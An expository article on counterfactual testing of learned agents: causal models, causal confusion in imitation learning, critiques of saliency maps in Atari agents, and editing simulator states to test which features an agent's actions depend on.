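# Counterfactual worlds: testing what an agent's actions depend on

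## What it means for an agent to depend on a feature

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include programs that play video games, robot arms, and language models that shop on a website for a customer. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers tuned by training, and people can rarely tell from those numbers what the agent's actions depend on.

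An agent's success at a task doesn't reveal which features it depends on. A program that plays Pong, the old table-tennis video game, can position its paddle by watching the ball or by watching the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball up and down. Both methods win points, and they lead to different actions only when the opponent's paddle stops following the ball, which may rarely happen in ordinary play. A counterfactual test can create that situation. The tester copies the agent's world, changes one thing in the copy while trying to keep the rest the same, and checks whether the agent acts differently. Stating exactly what such a test measures requires some terms from the mathematics of cause and effect.

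### The agent and its world

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) uses four equations to describe how an agent and its world interact at each time step t.

- World state: wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω). The state now follows from the state one step ago and the agent's last action.
- Observation: oₜ = O(wₜ, ω). The agent receives some part or view of the state.
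- Memory: mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω). The agent combines the new observation with what it has stored.
- Action: aₜ = A(mₜ, ω). The agent acts on the contents of its memory.

The state w contains every fact about the environment at a given moment. Each of these facts, such as the position of a ball or the price of a product, is a state variable. The observation o is what the agent receives, such as pixels, text or a web page. M and A together make up the policy.

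The symbol ω is the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates everything in the run that looks like chance. Fix ω and the run is deterministic, so the same agent in the same starting state will do the same thing again, to the last step. (This holds for programs. A physical robot in a physical kitchen has no seed to fix.)

The state affects the action only through observation and memory, so a variable that has no effect on what the agent observes cannot affect what it does. Each action also affects the next state, so what an agent observes later depends partly on its own earlier behaviour. This matters a great deal for agents that learn by imitation.

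### Seeing, setting and supposing

A set of equations like these, each computing one variable from others plus some chance, is a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines it by four parts: background variables U, which come from outside the model; variables V, which the model accounts for; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from background variables and other variables in V; and a probability distribution over U. The functions have a direction. For example, air pressure determines the position of a barometer needle, but moving the needle doesn't change the air pressure.

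An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, where X is the sum of the throws and Y the difference. If we observe a sum of 2, the difference must be 0, because both dice show a one. If somebody instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, that is the intervention do(X = 2), and the chance of a zero difference stays at 1/6.

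The barometer is a stock example in philosophy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses it. Low air pressure moves the needle and brings the storm, but the needle and the storm don't affect each other. A café owner might keep a barometer by the door and take in the outdoor tables on some days. Does she go by the needle or by the sky?

The easiest question is how often she takes in the tables on days when the needle is low, P(tables in | needle low). This is a question of association, and we can answer it from a diary of past days. She will nearly always take them in, whether she goes by the needle or the sky, because low pressure moves the needle and darkens the sky together.

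A question of intervention asks how often the owner would take in the tables if somebody set the needle to low, P(tables in | do(needle = low)). To answer it, somebody has to turn the needle on days chosen by a coin flip or something else unconnected with the weather. An experimenter who checks the pressure first and turns the needle to match learns nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its own version of the case. The change must also be "surgical", meaning that it may affect the outcome only through the thing changed. The experiment fails if the owner takes in the tables because a stranger is fiddling with her barometer.

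The counterfactual question concerns a single occasion. Last Tuesday the needle was low and she took in the tables. Would she have taken them in that same Tuesday, with the same sky and in the same mood, if the needle had been high? Yₓ(u) denotes the value that Y takes for a particular unit u (this patient, this day, this run) when X is set to x.

The average effect of an intervention doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model in which half of all patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it, yet every patient who died under treatment would have lived without it. The treatment saves as many patients as it kills, so a perfect clinical trial finds no effect. No trial can reveal these individual effects, because no patient can go through the same illness twice. With a software agent, a tester can restore the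 state, keep the seed ω, change one variable and run the agent again, which makes programs far better subjects for counterfactual questions than people are.

### Dependence, proper and spurious

An agent's action depends on a variable X if setting X to another value, with the rest held fixed, changes the probabilities of its actions. In symbols, with R for the rest, there are values x and x′ and some setting r for which

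P(a | do(X = x, R = r)) ≠ P(a | do(X = x′, R = r)).

The definition compares probabilities because many policies choose partly by chance. A language model that sees the same page twice, for example, may click on different links. If the randomness is also held fixed, we can compare single actions instead. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) writes this version as Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε), where D is the decision, Dₓ is the decision after do(X = x), and ε is the background noise, which is the same on both sides.

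A tester who changes one feature and holds "the rest" fixed must decide what to do with features that depend on the one changed. For example, raising the price of a product in a web shop also raises the basket total. Keeping the total at its old value lets the tester measure the direct effect of the displayed price on the agent's action, while letting the total rise measures the price's overall effect, including any effect through the total.

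An agent should depend on some features, just as a driver's actions should depend on whether a pedestrian is in the road. Spurious reliance is dependence on a feature that accompanied the right action in training but does not make it right. In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) give the example of a program that assigns urgent care. Because arm pain often accompanies a heart attack, the program learns to rely on it and recommends emergency care for someone with a minor arm injury. But Gajcin and Dusparic also note that the program should consider arm pain when it decides how to treat an injured arm, so whether a feature is spurious depends on the situation.

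The companion feature often enters the data through a confounder, a common cause of two variables that do not affect each other. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of roads that are bright and busy by day and dark and empty at night, because people are mostly active while the sun is up. A self-driving car trained on these roads can learn to associate brightness with traffic, then fail on a night when a special event fills the street.

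Training adjusts a policy to raise a score, and this can leave the policy dependent on a feature that merely accompanies the proper one. Call the proper feature u and its companion v. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), u might be the shape and position of an object that a robot has to pick up, and v the background texture. If the two always occur together in training, a policy that reads u and a policy that reads v choose the same actions and earn the same score. Which feature the policy comes to use then often depends on which is easier to learn, and a texture can be easier than a shape. According to the same paper, a policy can learn a shortcut such as v even when u predicts the correct action better.

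A feature that fails in rare situations can even predict better overall than one that works everywhere. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes a small environment in which a model must predict a reward. One feature works in every situation, but noise corrupts it with probability p. The other is perfect in the common situation and useless in a rare one, which an agent moving at random reaches with a probability on the order of 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of steps to get there. For n = 10, that is around one in a thousand. If p is 5 per cent, the second feature gives the lower error, so preferring it is correct for a learner that minimises error.

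### The brake light

The name for this failure in agents comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest form is behavioural cloning: record what the expert observed and did, then train a network to predict the action from the observation. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described what can go wrong. (In the text they mostly wrote "causal misidentification". The phrase in the title stuck.)

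They asked the reader to imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B gets the same image with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings well, but on the road only B can drive, because A brakes only when the light is already on. A fits the recordings because braking lasts for many frames and the light is on in all but the first. A policy that copies the light therefore errs on only one frame per stop, but that is the frame in which the driver starts to brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates the case with the hazard on the road as the confounder, a common cause of the braking and of the light.

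The experiments used five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents already trained by trial and error. Each task had a "confounded" version, in which the learner also saw the expert's previous action as an extra number or a symbol drawn on the screen, and an "original" version without this cue. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations. Since experts tend to repeat their previous action, the extra cue predicts the next action well.

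All the policies reached near-zero error on demonstrations held back from training. When the policies were put in control, the confounded ones needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower error on the held-back demonstrations but still earned less reward. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' driving results from the game GTA V. Giving the policy the car's past positions improved its fit to held-back data, lowering perplexity from 0.989 to 0.834. But the distance driven fell from 269 to 145 and collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, though with a wide spread.

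Their remedy was to train one network that could run on any subset of the input variables, test different subsets in the environment, and use the rewards to choose one. On MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes.

Not everyone accepted this diagnosis. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) noted that the 2019 study had added its misleading cue to simplified environments by hand, and studied the more common case, in which a policy infers its last action from past observations and repeats it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) went further, calling the causal explanation confused. It attributes the problem to feedback, because a robot that has begun to brake keeps braking, and its own actions carry it into situations unlike the expert's. The paper proposes measuring that shift and correcting for it. This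 dispute over the remedy matters less for testing, since both sides describe a policy whose action would change if somebody switched the light on or off.

The problem persists in robot learning. *BPP* (2026) reports that robot imitation learning still makes little use of past observations because adding them often hurts performance, and *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes sensitivity to irrelevant visual content as unresolved even in large pretrained robot policies.

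### Why watching is not enough

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe causally confused agents as having low error on recorded data but performing poorly when deployed. Poor performance can reveal the confusion, but an agent that stays in its training environment may never show it, because the two features keep occurring together there. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore want even agents that perform optimally to be checked. Déletang and colleagues had two agents that both collected nearly every reward in a maze, and only changes to the maze revealed that one of them was following the floor.

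The formal reason is short. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* defines the ideal policy by the condition P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), meaning that once u is given, v makes no difference to the action. But suppose that v is always the same for a given u. Then the condition holds in the record for every policy whatsoever, including one that reads nothing but v, because learning v after u adds no information. The condition has content only for combinations of u and v that never occurred, and a longer record of the same environment contains no more of those than a short one. (If the features separate once in a thousand runs, the record does hold some evidence, though only a few cases and perhaps odd ones.)

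Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but implies different effects of interventions. Observations can even suggest the wrong direction for an effect. In one of their examples, 74 per cent of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. Yet 25 per cent would survive if everyone took it, and 40 per cent if no one did. Doctors had been prescribing the drug mostly to people with a natural resistance to the disease, the only people it helps.

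More sophisticated statistics on the same record also fail. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard method for discovering causes from passive data on confounded MountainCar. It measures how much information each variable still gives about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. The two true causes fell from 0.377 and 0.707 bits to 0.013 and 0.019, and the planted cue fell from 0.654 to 0.027. Taken literally, the results show no cause among the three, and the planted cue comes closest. The method fails because the previous state and action already determine the current state, as they do in many environments.

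Studying an agent's failures can mislead too. In a task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background appeared with the horizontal pull. Tested against that background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, bringing that book down, and it succeeded 44 per cent of the time. One method compared failed with successful states and appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the policy failed. Another method traced the failures to the demonstrations that paired a horizontal pull with a white background, and rebalancing the data on that basis raised success to 84 per cent.

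## Turning a suspicion into a testable claim

The suspicion that the Pong agent watches its opponent is so vague that hardly any experiment could prove it wrong. It is unclear whether the suspicion would be correct if moving the opponent's paddle changed the agent's move only once in a hundred tries, or only while the ball was far away. A tester who decides what counts after seeing the results can nearly always choose a definition that fits the suspicion.

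### What to settle before the test

A testable claim specifies the variable to change, the values to give it, the states in which to change it, the behaviour to record, and the result that would show the claim to be false. In Pong, for example, an experimenter could take 500 random frames from ordinary play in which the ball is moving towards the agent. In each frame, they would move the opponent's paddle to the top, middle and bottom of its range and change nothing else. To use invented numbers, if the claim is true, the agent's next move should change in at least 10 per cent of cases. If it changes in fewer than 2 per cent, the claim is false, and anything in between is inconclusive.

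Each of these choices can decide the outcome. "The opponent" could mean the paddle's position, its speed or its presence on the screen, and deleting the paddle produces a game that the agent has never seen. A shift of two pixels may have no effect where a shift of forty would, so a null result covers only the values tried. The agent may use the cue in some states and ignore it in others. Points are a poor measure of behaviour if the agent can return the ball from several positions, because its moves could change a great deal while its score stayed the same. A policy that chooses partly by chance will sometimes change its move when nothing in the frame has changed, so the tester also has to run the unchanged frame twice and set the threshold above the difference between those two runs.

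People often skip the last item, the result that would refute the claim. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) listed the lack of concrete null and alternative outcomes among the main obstacles to learning how neural networks work. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still called for predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for success or failure.

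Settling these choices beforehand matters because an analyst who is free to pick among reasonable settings can reach different conclusions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this effect on the task of finding which internal parts of GPT-2 small, an old and small language model, let it work out who receives something in a sentence. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published software, 7,561 produced a conclusion, and two of those conclusions picked at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late ones. The study covered one model and one task, and it concerned a network's insides rather than an agent's actions, so the 73.2 per cent figure doesn't carry over, but analysts testing an agent's actions have the same freedom to choose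 their settings.

When a tester changes an early step of a multi-step agent and lets the agent carry on, the tester must also choose whether the later steps draw fresh random numbers or reuse the original ones. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, worked through a chain of four steps, in which one step retrieves information, a later one acts on it, and the other two have no influence. With fresh random numbers, redoing the first step, which has no influence, appeared to lower the outcome by 0.50. This was exactly as much as redoing the retrieval, because the retrieval was redrawn in both cases. Reusing the original numbers correctly brought the first step's effect to zero. But on about one run in ten the retrieval's effect also came out at exactly zero, because its direct influence and its influence through the later step cancelled. So refuting a claim that a step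 matters requires finding no effect over many runs, rather than in a single run.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

The best-known case of researchers not doing this comes from game-playing agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019, presented at ICLR 2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined how researchers used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the screen, measure the change in the network's output, and repeat this across the image. Other methods calculate the output's sensitivity to each pixel, mask whole objects, or use attention weights built into the network. The result looks like a heat map laid over the game and is very tempting to read as a record of what the agent is thinking about.

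Atrey and colleagues found that 11 of 90 papers used these maps to explain what an agent was doing, and they collected 46 claims from those 11. All 46 claims treated the bright areas as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Some of the claims are hard to imagine testing. One is that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another is that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" when it has 13 cars left to pass, but it is unclear what the agent would have done if it had not been celebrating.

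The three exceptions show that a test can be simple. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they put an extra pellet next to a path from training. The agent went straight past it. They also turned the triangle of enemy ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned that it needed to surface for oxygen. They ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

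For everyone else, Atrey and colleagues proposed a template:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

X is something a person can point to on the screen, such as the bricks. R is what the agent has supposedly learned to recognise, and B is what it supposedly does as a result. The template separates one observation (the map is bright here) from two inferences that people tend to mix with it. For each claim, the tester still has to choose the new values, the states and the result that would refute it.

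### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own on agents they had trained for 40 million steps. They used Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games that lets a tester edit the game's state directly.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and clears the top rows. According to a much-repeated story, trained agents learn to do this deliberately, and saliency maps seem to support this because they highlight the tunnel. Put into the template, the claim is that the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and it manoeuvres the paddle to hit the ball there.

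If so, the bright spot should follow the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues slid the whole pattern of bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The tunnel might have been too far from the paddle, which was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left and mirroring the scene. Neither change brought back the original pattern. The brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

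That result refutes the reading of the map, but it doesn't quite refute the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, because the experiment recorded saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent might aim only at tunnels on one side of the screen, or aim at all of them while the map shows something else.

The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The maps usually highlighted the player's figure, as one would expect, and often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly. The score says nothing about where the enemies are. But Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same route will see the same scores at the same points, and it could use the number as a bookmark that tells it which move comes next. The hypothesis was that the agent uses the score as a guide to traverse the board. Atrey and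 colleagues changed the display in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They set it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and counted down by 1 to 20 at each step.

They averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of play. All four changes altered the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, though the size of the effect varied. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course over time whether the agent played normally or badly.

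So the agent's actions did depend on the displayed score, and the map was right to flag it. What the map couldn't do was tell apart changes that hurt the agent a lot from changes that hurt it less. (Reward is also a blunt measure. An early death shows that some moves changed, without showing which ones.)

For each of the four changes, Atrey and colleagues compared the difference in reward with the difference in saliency and found correlations between 0.041 and 0.274. The paper's main text wrongly calls all but one of these correlations insignificant. The p-values in its appendix show that only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. The conclusion mostly holds, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation, but the relationship is weak rather than absent.

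The third hypothesis was that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them. On the maps, enemies close to the player seemed brighter. Atrey and colleagues first checked this on 1,000 frames of ordinary play. In the maps made by masking objects, the correlation between distance and brightness ranged from −0.298 for one enemy to 0.119 for another, with no consistent direction. When they then moved the enemies nearer and farther away by hand, the correlations shrank to between −0.063 and 0.039, and none were significant.

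In the maps made by blurring, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters set the distance themselves, only one enemy still showed a significant effect in that direction, and it was small (−0.126). Someone who had only observed would have found a real correlation but drawn the wrong conclusion about its cause.

None of this shows that the agent ignores nearby enemies, and it may dodge them well. To find out, a tester would move an enemy into the agent's path and record which way the agent turns.

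### Saliency maps as a source of suspicions

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and should not serve as explanations. Researchers have kept making the maps and still largely describe them as exploratory. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 32 works on them, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their use on agents as primarily exploratory. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that a map can't be checked against the true reasons for a deep network's choice, because nobody knows those reasons. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that such methods can run through, so researchers can test them on a complicated machine whose workings are completely known.

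Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well the maps raise suspicions about image classifiers. They planted a cue in the training data, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of younger children, and trained models that relied on it. To check that a model relied on the tag, they intervened by adding the tag to other X-rays and counting how often the answer switched. The maps could confirm a visible tag that the tester already suspected. They did worse with a blurred background, and they couldn't reliably expose a cue that the tester didn't know about. They also raised false alarms, marking the tag as important in models that didn't use it.

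Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use. None of the explanation methods helped participants who had not been warned about a possible planted cue. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a related mathematical result for two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It shows that if a model is reasonably flexible, nobody can conclude without strong extra assumptions that a user of these methods predicts its response to a changed input better than random guessing would.

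A source of suspicions can often be wrong and still be useful if the suspicions are easy to check. In Amidar, for example, few people would have thought to test the score display if the map hadn't highlighted it, and the display turned out to matter. The danger is that a tester who trusts the map will never check the features it doesn't highlight.

### Why not test everything?

If choosing is this hard, a tester might prefer to change every feature in turn. With N features and M new values for each, there are N × M single changes, so thirty features with four new values each give 120. Each change has to be tested in many states, and a policy that chooses by chance needs several runs per state. With the 500 frames of the Pong example and 20 runs per frame, 120 changes require 1.2 million runs. This is feasible on a fast simulator, such as the emulator that Maier and colleagues built, which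 runs about three million steps a second on one graphics card. A robot arm that takes a minute per attempt would need more than two years.

Single changes can also miss a dependence. Suppose that a driving policy brakes if it sees either a pedestrian or a lit brake light on the dashboard. When both are present, removing either one changes nothing, and the tester wrongly concludes that neither matters. To catch this, the tester has to change features together. There are N(N − 1)/2 × M² ways to change exactly two of N features. For the same thirty features, that is 6,960 changes, which take nearly 70 million runs. Changing any number of them at once gives (M + 1)ᴺ − 1 possibilities, about 9 × 10²⁰. Even 34 on-off switches have 17 billion possible settings, according to a tutorial from SBA Research (2019).

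Software testers have a partial answer to the problem of having too many combinations to try. According to NIST, the US standards agency, most software failures involve only one or two factors, and it has seen none that needed more than six. Testing every pair of values isn't enough, because many failures appear only when three or more conditions hold. But NIST says that tests covering every combination of four to six factors give very strong assurance. The number of tests stays manageable because a single test covers many combinations. Ten on/off switches have 960 three-way combinations of settings, and SBA Research gives a set of 13 tests that covers them all. The size of such a set grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

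This works well for finding out whether anything goes wrong, but less well for finding out why, because each of those tests changes several features at once and a different action could be due to any of them. The tester then has to change the suspected features separately. NIST also drew its rule from the failures of ordinary software, and it is far from obvious that the rule holds for a neural network, which can mix hundreds of inputs in a single sum.

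### Shortening the list

In practice, the tester has to leave most features out, and usually asks someone who knows the task which ones to test. An expert can say that a score display shouldn't guide a player's moves, a judgement that can't be made from statistics alone. But experts suspect the cues that would occur to a person, and a network may have learned to use one that no person would think of.

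Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used a language model to generate suspicions about text classifiers that read a pair of sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The language model read training examples without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", each written as a small piece of code that could run on any example. Removing duplicates and broken code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then kept the patterns that tended to occur with a particular label in two separate parts of the data, and ranked these to choose ten. The method can only find cues that fit into a line of code, so it would miss cues of topic or style.

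A tester can also reduce the work by testing in fewer states. For much of a Pong rally the ball is far away and the agent's next move makes little difference, so a tester might keep only the frames where the move matters. Gajcin and Dusparic's ReCCoVER likewise confines its search to critical states. Language-model agents can have long runs, so a tester similarly needs to find the steps worth changing. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes ErrorProbe, which starts from a visible symptom, traces its dependencies backwards to candidate steps, and checks those steps by running them.

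The rule for picking steps affects what the tester finds. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a "point-of-commitment" rule, which picks the last step at which a redo still measurably changes the outcome. On the four-step chain described earlier, Mahale found that this rule picked the step that carried out the action in all 60 trials, while looking for the largest effect with the original random numbers picked the retrieval step in 52 of them. The first method suits a claim about when it became too late to change the outcome, and the second suits a claim about which step's choice made the difference, so the tester needs to know which kind of claim is being tested. Testing a claim only in decisive states supports it only for those states.

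The last way to shorten the list uses cases that already exist. Before editing anything, Ravuru and Srivastava looked for training examples in which the cue was present but the label that usually goes with it was wrong. Take sentence pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation but doesn't contradict the first. A model that relies on negation should answer "contradiction" there too often. In symbols, with b = 1 when the cue is present, y the right label, ŷ the model's answer and c the label that usually goes with the cue, they computed

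P(ŷ = c | b = 1, y ≠ c)

and compared it with the rate at which the model gives the answer c when the cue is absent. If the first rate isn't significantly higher, the feature drops out.

This screen takes almost no work, because the examples already exist. It isn't proof, though, because sentences with a negation may also differ from the others in some other way that misleads the model. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore edited the cue out of real examples while keeping the right label the same. All ten features had passed the screen on both of the models they tested, BERT and RoBERTa, but the edits confirmed nine of them on BERT and only six on RoBERTa.

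A strong association in the data was an even poorer guide. The pattern most strongly tied to its label, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, failed the test on both models. It may have failed only narrowly, since removing it had an average effect of 7.4 percentage points, close to the 7.9 for negation, which passed. But the pattern is rare, so there were few examples to edit. In film reviews, words like "stupid" very reliably accompanied the verdict, yet the edits revealed no dependence on any of the 13 word patterns tested across two collections.

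To apply the same screen to an agent, a tester searches its logs for moments when the cue and the proper feature didn't match, such as a rally in which the opponent's paddle lagged well behind the ball, and checks which of the two the agent followed. A few dozen such moments could save the tester a lot of work building tests. If the logs contain none, the screen gives no evidence about that feature either way, and the tester shouldn't drop it from the list.

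## Changing the state inside a simulator

If the cue and the proper feature always vary together in the logs, the tester has to create situations where they don't. This is easiest in a simulator, where the state of the world is a set of numbers in a computer's memory. In Pong, those numbers include the heights of the two paddles, the ball's position and velocity, and the score. The tester can change them to put the opponent's paddle where it would never go by itself.

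### Save, copy, change, compare

To find out whether a Pong agent reads the opponent's paddle, a tester would go through these steps:

1. Run the game to a chosen moment and save everything: the game's state, the source of its random numbers, and whatever the agent carries over from one step to the next.
2. Make two copies.
3. In one copy, set the opponent's paddle to a new height.
4. Update every variable that follows from the height. If the game stores the paddle's top and bottom edges separately, both have to move.
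5. Have the game draw the screen again from the edited state.
6. Let the agent play on in both copies, with the same random numbers.
7. Compare its actions.

A tester can check the setup by running the steps once with no edit. The two copies should then match exactly, and if they don't, the tester has forgotten to save something.

Until the agent chooses its first action, the copies differ only in the paddle, so any difference in that action is due to the paddle. Later differences are harder to interpret, because one changed move leads to a different position, which leads to other changed moves. In some worlds, differences grow very fast. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026), language models experimented on simulated physics puzzles, including one with a catapult. According to a rule the models worked out, changing the drop height by 0.25 units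 shifts the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units, and in some regions small changes have erratic effects. If a tester compared only the final outcomes in such a world, nearly every edit would seem to matter.

Keeping the random numbers the same takes some care, because they can come from several places. The policy may choose actions partly at random, the game has its own randomness, and the usual test protocol for Atari agents adds more by repeating the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games and stored the key to each game's random numbers in its state, so that copying the state also copies the game's randomness.

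Even then, the same seed can produce different random events in the two copies. Suppose a game draws one random number per enemy at each step, all from a single stream, and the tester adds an enemy to one copy. Other enemies in that copy may then receive numbers that would have gone to their neighbours, so the copies differ in far more than the added enemy. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a method that replays failed tasks from the point where they went wrong, avoids this by drawing its disturbances, such as an unstable grasp, once at the beginning of a stage, so that every branch from the same state gets the same disturbances. *CG-World* (2026) reserves the label "strict counterfactual" for branches that start from a fully recorded run and keep both the outside randomness and the untouched mechanisms fixed.

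### Simulators built for branching

Déletang and colleagues used a simulator that records a run as a chain of triples (ω, sₜ, xₜ), where ω is the random seed, sₜ combines the state of the world with the agent's memory, and xₜ combines the observation with the action. With the seed fixed, a tester can rewind to any step and replay the run identically from there. Changing the seed at the first step produces a new run, while changing the state at step t produces a branch that shares its first t − 1 steps with the original run. The tester can also force events that would never happen on their own, such as a tile of lava appearing next to the agent.

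Most research on game-playing agents uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs the original Atari games. In 2019, testers could not use it to resume play from a state they had modified. In *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) therefore rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. Each rewritten game has a "Config" structure for data normally set once at the start and a "State" structure for data that can change from frame to frame. A tester can pause at any frame, export the state, edit it and resume. Each of the paper's experiments took fewer than 200 lines of code.

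A rewritten game isn't quite the same as the original. Nobody outside the original companies has the source code, and the same sequence of moves produces slightly different pictures in Toybox and in the original. Tosch and colleagues therefore accepted a looser match. They trained 30 agents per game and checked that the agents earned similar scores, and ranked in roughly the same order, in both versions.

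### What each kind of change tests

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished adding or removing an object from changing one of its values. Removing an object tests whether the agent's behaviour depends on that object being there. Tosch and colleagues removed bricks to test whether Breakout agents aim at tunnels, a question that the saliency experiments described earlier leave open. For each brick in the wall, they removed every other brick in its column, so that one more hit would complete a tunnel, and counted the steps until the agent hit the remaining brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should complete any of them fairly quickly. Their agents were very fast in one column near the centre, and somewhat slower in the column to its left and for a few bricks at the upper left. The remaining bricks all took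 about equally long. When they watched the games, they saw the agents hit the ball to predictable places whatever the wall looked like. This is good evidence against deliberate tunnelling, at least in the agents they trained.

But removing an object also removes its effects. Without enemies, for example, the player lives longer, so its later moves will differ even if the agent ignored enemies.

Changing a value once tests how the agent responds to that value at that moment. Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 angles, five degrees apart, and the agent coped with most of them, probably including some it had never encountered. It scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally, but no agent could have scored, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever. A tester therefore has to check that success is still possible after the change.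 When the ball went straight up, the agent sometimes kept bouncing it on the exact centre of the paddle and made no progress, a failure it could have avoided. The effect of a single change can also wear off. If the tester moves the opponent's paddle in Pong, the game soon brings it back to the ball, so the tester has to record the agent's response at once.

To hold a variable fixed, the tester overwrites it at every step. This suits claims about behaviour that unfolds over time. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) offers a version of Seaquest in which the oxygen stays at 100 per cent. An agent that surfaces because its oxygen is low should stop surfacing in this version. But a fixed variable no longer responds to anything, which can change the result even if the agent hasn't changed. A Pong opponent stuck in one place misses more balls, so the agent's score could rise while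 its moves stayed the same.

Finally, the tester can change a rule of motion. The enemies in Amidar normally patrol in fixed loops, and Tosch and colleagues replaced them with enemies that chase the player on sight. An agent that has memorised the patrols should do badly against them, but so might an agent that watches the enemies closely, because pursuers are harder to escape. The tester can distinguish these explanations by training a new agent under the changed rule. If the new agent does well, the changed game is not too hard, and the first agent did badly because of what it had learned. Witty and colleagues preferred to treat altered rules as a separate problem of transferring skills to a new task.

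### Editing the state or painting the picture

A tester could also leave the state unchanged and paint over part of the image before the agent receives it. For a single decision, the two methods are equivalent if they produce the same image, but they differ when the game continues. If the tester paints the opponent's paddle at the top of the screen while the real one is at the bottom, the ball will fly through the painted paddle and bounce off what looks like empty space. The agent then sees events that break the game's rules. With an edited state, the ball bounces off the paddle where the agent sees it, and the game's own code draws the image, without smudges or leftover pixels.

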